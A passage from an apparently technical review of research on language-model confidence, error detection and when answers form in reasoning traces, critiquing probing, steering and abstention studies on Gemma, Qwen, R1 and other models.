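The probe might only detect whether Gemma knows the answer. To test this, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and controlled for the share that were right. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was right, raising the AUROC from a baseline of 0.915 to 0.934. But this analysis must have covered far more than the 856 difficult trials, where the baseline was 0.475, so the result in the last row may still depend on whether Gemma knows the answer.

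The researchers also report that the directions for the verification reply and for this measure of knowledge are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. The two signals can still be correlated. For example, if one probe uses only one activation and a second probe uses only another, their directions are perpendicular, but their scores rise and fall together whenever the two activations do.

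Interventions suggest that the newline can support error detection but is not essential for it. The researchers measured detection with d′, which is zero when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often and increases as the gap between the two rates grows. Scrambling the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, while restoring the last answer token's state at layer 15 recovered it fully. Replacing the newline's state with an average had almost no effect unless the researchers also replaced the last answer token's state. The evaluation may therefore begin within the answer, although restoring the last token also restores some of the answer's content.

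### Is a second pass a separate evaluation?

Kumaran and colleagues compare the two passes to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, Gemma retrieves an answer in the first pass and assesses a completed answer in the second. This fits Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which choice and confidence must rest on partly independent evidence but need not draw on separate stores of knowledge.

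A second pass could also fit the postdecisional account, in which the original evidence keeps accumulating after the choice. Further computation might change the model's preference from "sett" to "form" without any dedicated process for evaluating answers. The study's main comparison, between verbal confidence and token log-probabilities, cannot rule out this explanation.

The researchers also asked Gemma to check wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers. However, a first-order model could reject another model's answer simply because it rates a different one higher. Its own errors are harder to reject because they are the wrong answers it rates highest.

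The newline probe predicted successful corrections much better for these supplied answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. This is weaker support for a separate evaluation than it seems, because Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly the first time and could often correct the supplied answer just by returning to its original one.

Researchers could use the 20 sampled answers for a stricter test. They could select questions on which Gemma gave the same wrong answer every time, then have it verify that answer and write a new one without reasoning. Frequent corrections on these questions would be hard to explain with a first-order account, because the generation process would consistently favour the error.

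The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave broadly similar results. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%, and it endorsed about half of its wrong answers. But across all its answers, log-probability predicted its "Y" or "N" better than verbal confidence did (AUROC 0.750 versus 0.703). Verbal confidence predicted better only on wrong answers, so Gemma's overall result does not hold for every model.

### The decision-truth gap

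A "Y" may show that a model judges its answer correct, or that it is prepared to stand by the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran argues that verbal confidence mainly reflects the second, which he calls commit-readiness.

The experiment has two phases. The model first answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in the answer. In the second phase, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Nothing in the first phase mentions abstention. The decision-truth gap compares how well a confidence signal predicts the two outcomes on the same trials:

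gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

For Gemma 4 31B, confidence ratings given in words predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.53, a gap of about 0.26. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning. The factual questions had four options, and the science and maths questions, from the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, had ten.

| Model | Questions | Rating in words | Rating from 0 to 100 | Calibrated confidence |
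|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Factual | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Factual | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Factual | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Science and maths | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Science and maths | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Science and maths | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | Science and maths | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

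Ratings in words predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness in all eight tests. Calibrated confidence mostly predicted the two about equally well, but for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on factual questions it predicted abstention clearly better. Removing the abstention prompt's warning that some questions had no correct option cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions from 72% to 35%, but ratings in words still predicted abstention better than correctness.

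Differences between the prompts may account for part of the difference between the signals. The rating and abstention prompts are identical through the model's answer, so anything the model computes from that text can affect both. Calibrated confidence comes from an earlier prompt with different instructions and no answer. A fairer comparison would include a probability measured with the model's answer in the prompt, such as Kadavath and colleagues' P(True).

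### Could a threshold produce the gap?

A signal can predict abstention much better than it predicts correctness, even if it only estimates correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6. Confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. If it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65, the gap is 0.35, even though the model has no separate tendency to commit.

Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts. In the first, verbal confidence is a noisy reading of a truth signal. In the second, it also contains a decision component unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. To distinguish them, he used calibrated confidence as a stand-in for the truth signal and removed the part of verbal confidence that it could predict:

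verbal confidence = α + β × calibrated confidence + residual

He expected the residual to predict neither abstention nor correctness under the first account, and only abstention under the second. For ratings in words, the residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which matches the second prediction. When he reversed the procedure, the residual of calibrated confidence still predicted both outcomes, with a median AUROC of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

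The prediction that Kumaran attributes to the first account does not follow from it, because noise in the model's confidence can also push it across the abstention threshold. Suppose confidence is the sum of real evidence and random error, each normally distributed with the same variance, and the model abstains when the total is below average. If the evidence is removed perfectly, the remaining error cannot predict correctness, but it still predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83. A model that abstains based on a noisy estimate of whether it is right would therefore produce the same pattern as one with a separate readiness to commit.

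The test rules out noise that enters only when the model writes its rating. Ratings and abstention decisions share something that calibrated confidence does not capture, but it could be a mistaken estimate of correctness. Kumaran does not claim that verbal confidence stops being confidence, and he notes that a subjective estimate can match the truth poorly.

He places particular weight on tests in which the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so that answers with higher residual confidence tended to be right less often. Coarse ratings can produce this reversal by themselves. Suppose a model rates two answers "Almost certain", with calibrated confidence of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The regression predicts a higher rating for the first, so the first gets the lower residual despite being more likely to be right. The clearest case is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on science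 and maths, over 98% of which were 100. The residual's AUROC for correctness there was 0.215, close to 1 minus the AUROC of 0.79 for calibrated confidence.

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. Separating commitment from correctness is harder in these models because calibrated confidence is a poor proxy for the truth signal that the residual analysis has to remove. Calibrated confidence was available for only seven combinations, and in four of those it predicted correctness less well than the ratings did.

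### A state that predicts abstention before the option appears

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations immediately after the answer, in a prompt that did not mention abstention. At layer 38, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, while a probe for correctness reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options, the two probes peaked at 0.68 and 0.53, respectively. Gemma 3 showed a similar gap between the probes after the answer.

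This state precedes the abstention decision, but it does not show that the model has already begun to decide whether to abstain. The instructions that follow are the same on every trial, so the differences between decisions come from the question, the options and the answer, as with the "Y" and "N" replies. The model may form a general assessment of the answer and turn it into a decision to abstain only when it processes the instructions.

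Kumaran finds that activations along the decision probe's direction form two distinct groups, whose sizes closely match the numbers of answers the model gave and withheld. He takes this as evidence of a nearly categorical state. But the probe's direction was chosen to separate given answers from withheld ones, and with thousands of activations and 2,000 trials, a probe can separate its training examples even when the underlying difference is gradual. Kumaran computes the AUROCs on held-out trials but does not mention using them for this analysis. The near-perpendicular directions for abstention and correctness have the same limitation as those in the error-detection study.

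Steering provides more direct evidence of an effect on the decision. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low verbal ratings and another from answers with high and low calibrated confidence. He then removed their overlap:

v_specific = v − (v · u)u

Let v be the verbal-confidence vector and u the calibrated-confidence vector scaled to length 1. Over layers 31 to 40, the cosine similarity between the original vectors was 0.35 to 0.48, so removing v's component along u removed 12% to 23% of v's squared length. He added the remaining direction at the last token of the abstention prompt, scaled to 12% of the length of the residual stream.

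In a test on 200 questions, steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, possibly because the model normally abstained on only about 15% of questions. The part of the calibrated-confidence vector that did not overlap with verbal confidence also affected abstention.

This experiment avoids two problems with the earlier steering of Gemma 3. The vector comes from ratings made without an option to abstain, and the answer is already fixed in the prompt, so steering cannot change it. But Kumaran added the vector where the model makes its abstention decision, not where he found it, so the experiment shows that this direction can influence abstention, but not that the state after the answer normally does. He also reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

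### How seeing its own answer changes a model's confidence

In the commitment study, the model sees its own answer before it rates its confidence. In the error-detection study, it rates its confidence along with the answer but sees the answer again before verifying it. *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs* (2026), by Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva, finds that seeing an earlier answer can change a model's confidence. Models showed a choice-supportive bias, becoming more confident in an initial answer because they had chosen it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted the answer.

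*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* compares a model's confidence with and without memory of its first judgement. This is possible because researchers can obtain a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of that judgement, which human studies cannot do. The choice-supportive bias appeared in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Becoming more confident after seeing one's own choice can be rational. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the rater can use the choice to infer something about evidence it cannot see. But if a language model answers greedily and can reconstruct all the evidence behind its answer from the new prompt, seeing the answer adds no information and should not raise its confidence. If it can reconstruct only part of that evidence, some increase may be justified.

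The right response to contradictory advice depends on the adviser's reliability. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends the other. The odds in favour of the model's answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which corresponds to 63% confidence. A model that drops to 40% and changes its answer has given the advice too much weight. The two biases can make the same model too reluctant to change its answer when it sees that answer and too quick to change it when someone disagrees.

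*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that confidence in six open models was up to 26% higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as a user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration without retraining. The wording was the same in both cases, so a better assessment of the answer's content cannot explain the difference.

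This effect could contribute to the decision-truth gap. Kumaran's prompts describe the answer as the model's own both when asking for a rating and when offering the choice to abstain. If that label raised confidence more on some questions than on others, regardless of correctness, it could make ratings better predictors of abstention than of truth. A uniform increase would not do this, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of trials.

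### Before the abstention decision, after the answer choice

In Kumaran's experiment, the confidence rating comes before the abstention decision, so that decision cannot have influenced it, but the answer choice is already in the prompt. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 0.5 in an answer, and labelling the answer as the model's own raises its confidence to 0.7. If the model abstains below 0.6, it will now give the answer. Its confidence formed early enough to guide abstention, but the increase that changed the decision came from the answer choice.

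Confidence formed after the answer can still control behaviour, and steering it could change how often the model abstains. But it cannot serve as an independent check on the answer, because choosing that answer has already raised it. Calibrated confidence avoids the influence of a displayed answer, but it comes from the same logits that select the answer. Neither measure therefore isolates an assessment that existed before the choice.

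Researchers could measure how choosing an answer affects confidence by repeating Kumaran's second phase, presenting the same answer either as the model's own or as another model's. For each question, they would compare the state after the answer, the verbal rating and the abstention decision. If the label changed all three together, some of the apparent confidence before abstention would come from having chosen the answer. If it changed the rating but not abstention, the rating and abstention would depend less on a common signal than the decision-truth gap suggests.

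## Confidence and answer formation in models that reason first

Most of the experiments so far had models answer immediately, so the models had to choose an answer within a short stretch of text. A reasoning model first writes a trace, in which it works on the problem, checks its steps and often reconsiders. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model may settle on its answer before the trace begins, partway through or only at the end.

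The probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of confidence in these models. By then the reasoning trace usually contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and the probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. This may be why, for the reasoning models in the commitment study, calibrated confidence often predicted correctness less well than ratings did.

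Unlike other models, a reasoning model also decides after each tentative answer whether to stop or continue reasoning. Confidence that forms after a tentative answer can't have produced that answer, but it can still be predecisional with respect to the decision to stop.

### Markers of the choice

The simplest marker is the answer the model gives when an experimenter cuts the trace short and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. They call the probability of the model's leading answer after sentence i its step confidence, pᵢ. Without any reasoning it is p₀, and after the full trace it is pₙ. If pᵢ is below the midpoint between p₀ and pₙ, the model has no guess yet. Above the midpoint, it has a final guess if its answer matches the one it gives after the full trace,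 and a mid-guess if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

This definition uses confidence to locate the choice, so it can't show whether confidence or the choice came first. A better marker for that purpose is the earliest point after which the answer the model gives when its reasoning is cut short stays the same, whatever its probability.

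Cutting a trace short also interferes with the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating. A probe that predicts the eventual answer from activations avoids this because it leaves the reasoning undisturbed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the answer little better than chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, succeeded.

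The strictest marker is the point after which the probe's reading and the answer the model gives when cut short both stay the same. Researchers can identify this point only once the trace is complete, so methods that stop reasoning early to save computation have to guess where it is. *CALM* (2026) describes existing methods that stop when consecutive trial answers agree.

### One trace and three possible orders

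Suppose a model has to work out how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100. Counting the multiples of 5 gives 20, but four of those are also multiples of 25 and each add another zero, so the answer is 24. An experimenter cuts the reasoning trace at five points. At each point, the experimenter records the model's answer and separately asks how likely the model is to get the question right in the end. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last three rows are alternative results for the same trace.

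| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when cut short | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Confidence if it forms first | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Confidence if the answer forms first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Confidence if both develop together | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the first case, the model expects to succeed before it has the right answer. In the second, its confidence keeps rising after the answer has settled. In the third, both change between the same two measurements, though one could have changed slightly earlier. The classification also depends on which marker is used for answer formation. If a probe could already read 24 from the activations at 25%, the answer would count as forming first in the third case. Stopping when two trial answers agree is also risky, because in this trace the model would have stopped at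 25% with the wrong answer.

The wording of the confidence question also matters. If the experimenter asked about the current answer, a rating of 0.85 at the start would only mean that the model was overconfident in the answer 20. Most studies of reasoning traces measure confidence in the current answer, so they can't detect early confidence that the final answer will be correct.

The second pattern does not prove that the model evaluates its answer separately either. Suppose the model considers only 20 and 24, and its probability for 24 is 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90 at the five points. The answer settles on 24 at the 50% point, but confidence in the current answer goes from 0.70 to 0.60, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90, so it keeps rising after the answer has settled. The probability for 24 determines both the answer and the confidence.

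### How early the answer settles

On easy questions, a probe can often read the model's answer before the trace begins. Boppana and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. In 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU questions, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 0.9 from start to finish. In one trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of both the probes and the answers given when the trace was cut short started near chance and improved gradually.

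The researchers also had another language model read each partial trace and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer. They compared how quickly this model and the probe improved along the trace. For R1, the two rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the answer became detectable in the text and the activations at a similar pace. For GPT-OSS, the average differences were 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

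Other decisions can also form this early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering along the decision's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* probes for yes-or-no answers at the last token before the reasoning. It randomises which letter stands for "yes", so the probe can't succeed by predicting a letter.

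Scalena and colleagues studied maths, logic and science problems on which reasoning makes a difference, dropping traces if the model already answered correctly without it. The commitment boundary came, on average, 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Confidence usually rose abruptly. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest.

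Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Scalena and colleagues excluded many of the questions on which a model would have its answer from the start.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured an answer other than its final one for a while, and the probability of that answer averaged 0.69. Traces on the same maths problem tended to share these intermediate answers. Maths traces that contained one were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306).

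The trace often still contained hedging and rechecking after the boundary. To test whether this later text matters, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered numbers only after the boundary.

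| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, text up to the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, later text altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little to no influence on the answer. But altering half of the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model must still have been using it. The comparison is also uneven, because only errors placed after the boundary left the model an intact solution to use. The results better support the narrower conclusion that unaltered later text rarely changes the answer.

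### What an answer probe may be reading

A probe that seems to decode a model's final answer may only be decoding the answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using synthetic puzzles in which the model names several candidate answers as it works. They trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the final answer, both at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They included only cases where the model had not yet named its final answer.

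For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 97% accurate and the second was 22% accurate, compared with 19% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Both models wrote an ordinary explanation on request, with no separate reasoning mode.

Han and colleagues also replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. This suggests that naming a candidate and settling on an answer can be quite separate, although the researchers treat the experiment as exploratory.

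The result was different when Qwen3-8B used its reasoning mode on MMLU questions and the researchers used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the next option mentioned was 23 points more accurate. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above this baseline.

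On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. The probe was therefore not just detecting the correct option, which earlier studies could not rule out because their questions were mostly easy.

These experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so it is unclear why their results differ. Han and colleagues also tried a smaller version of R1, with a probe that covered only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe was 29% accurate, against a baseline of 27%. The low accuracy may be due to the narrower probe or to the model's size, since Boppana and colleagues found that answers generally became readable later in smaller versions of R1.

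### How confidence changes along the trace

Reasoning generally makes verbal confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure. However, the main results for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

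The researchers also cut traces at 11 evenly spaced points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating at each, using factual questions, on which reasoning does little to improve accuracy. Reasoning models' ratings became steadily better calibrated as their traces progressed, but other models' ratings did not. In one trace, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when the trace added a supporting fact, fell when it introduced Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it ruled him out. The answer came first in this trace, although the confidence may still have come from the same evidence as the answer.

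Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the traces that a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 had written for trivia questions, and asked the model to answer again. The table shows how this affected its accuracy and confidence ratings.

| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
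| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning trace left accuracy almost unchanged but made the confidence ratings much worse. The model therefore seems to base its confidence partly on alternatives it has already written down. In experiments with a DeepSeek model, a separate model that saw only the reasoning reconstructed very similar ratings. Such a rating comes after the tentative answers in the trace and may largely summarise them.

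In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on model activations to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes worked even before the model had fully formulated that answer. Using them to decide when to stop reasoning cut token use by 24% without reducing performance, which suggests that the models had information about correctness that they weren't using to stop.

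The way uncertainty changes over a reasoning trace can also help predict whether the answer is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that uncertainty fell along both correct and incorrect traces, so a decline alone doesn't show that a model will answer correctly. Features such as the slope and straightness of the decline predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models.

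A simpler measure is the length of the trace. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found that shorter traces were more likely to end in a correct answer, even among questions of similar difficulty. In OpenThinker2-32B, length separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73 over ten datasets. Counting how often a single word appeared, usually "maybe", did almost as well at 0.72, although the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

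Devic and colleagues argue that trace length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On a set of maths problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in other models. Its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on other kinds of question. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but the lengths of correct and incorrect traces overlapped a lot.

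The length of a model's reasoning results from all its decisions to continue, so length can't be the confidence signal that determines when the model stops. Length may still reflect such a signal if the model tends to continue when its confidence is low.

### Does low confidence trigger backtracking?

Boppana and colleagues compared how often R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in two groups of MMLU traces. These events occurred at 2.0% of steps in the 215 traces where the probe's reading for the eventual answer never fell below 0.9, and at 4.5% of steps in the rest. They take this as evidence that such events reflect real uncertainty, and they write in the abstract that the events occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading. The 2.0% rate in the confident traces is hard to reconcile with that description. The grouping also depends on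 the whole trace, so a trace counts as less confident if backtracking itself lowered the reading below 0.9.

If low confidence triggered backtracking, shifts in the probe's reading should tend to come before it. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as in other stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shift. The pattern also depended on the window length and how large a change the researchers counted as a shift.

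Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested the causal link directly in three 32-billion-parameter models. They identified every sentence in which a model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. After each proposal, they used a separate copy of the text to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then built a confidence vector from the high- and low-rated proposals, as in the earlier steering studies.

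They added this vector at the end of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". These words followed at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace but at most about 2% of final ones. For comparison, they built a stopping vector from the difference between final and earlier proposals. The last column of the table shows how much the confidence rating differed between adding and subtracting each vector. They selected the best vector for each test, so the vectors in that column may come from different datasets and layers.

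| Model | Vector | Backtracking probability, vector subtracted | Backtracking probability, vector added | Range of change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Stopping | +0.26 | −0.30 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stopping | +0.40 | −0.24 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill 32B | Confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | 6.1 |
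| R1 Distill 32B | Stopping | +0.43 | −0.38 | 0.6 |

The researchers built the confidence vector without using any information about backtracking, yet it changed backtracking about as much as the stopping vector did. The stopping vector barely changed the ratings. One would expect this asymmetry if confidence influences backtracking and the stopping vector acts on a later step. The layer results also fit this explanation, since the confidence vector affected backtracking most in the middle layers, while the stopping vector remained effective up to the last ones.

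The effect also extended beyond the next word. When the researchers kept adding the confidence vector after a proposal in the middle of a trace, the models made 4.2 fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average. When they subtracted it, the models made up to 4.8 more proposals and wrote about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little.

These experiments show that activity along the confidence direction can control backtracking, but they don't show that it is the usual trigger. Without steering, the rank correlation between a model's rating and whether it stopped was only 0.15, or 0.22 within a single trace. Because models stop after only a small share of their proposals, neither correlation could have exceeded about 0.6, but both are still low. A model may often recheck its answer by default, however confident it is.

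The vector may also partly encode how much checking the model has already done, rather than confidence alone. Models tend to use more confident language towards the end of a trace, so highly rated proposals may come disproportionately from there. Researchers could rule this out by building the vector only from proposals at the same stage, for example by comparing confident and unconfident first proposals.

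Even if the vector represents confidence, it mostly affects when the model stops reasoning and has little to do with which answer the model chooses. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average. In those traces, the model had already proposed its final answer before the first confidence rating that Cheng and colleagues collected.
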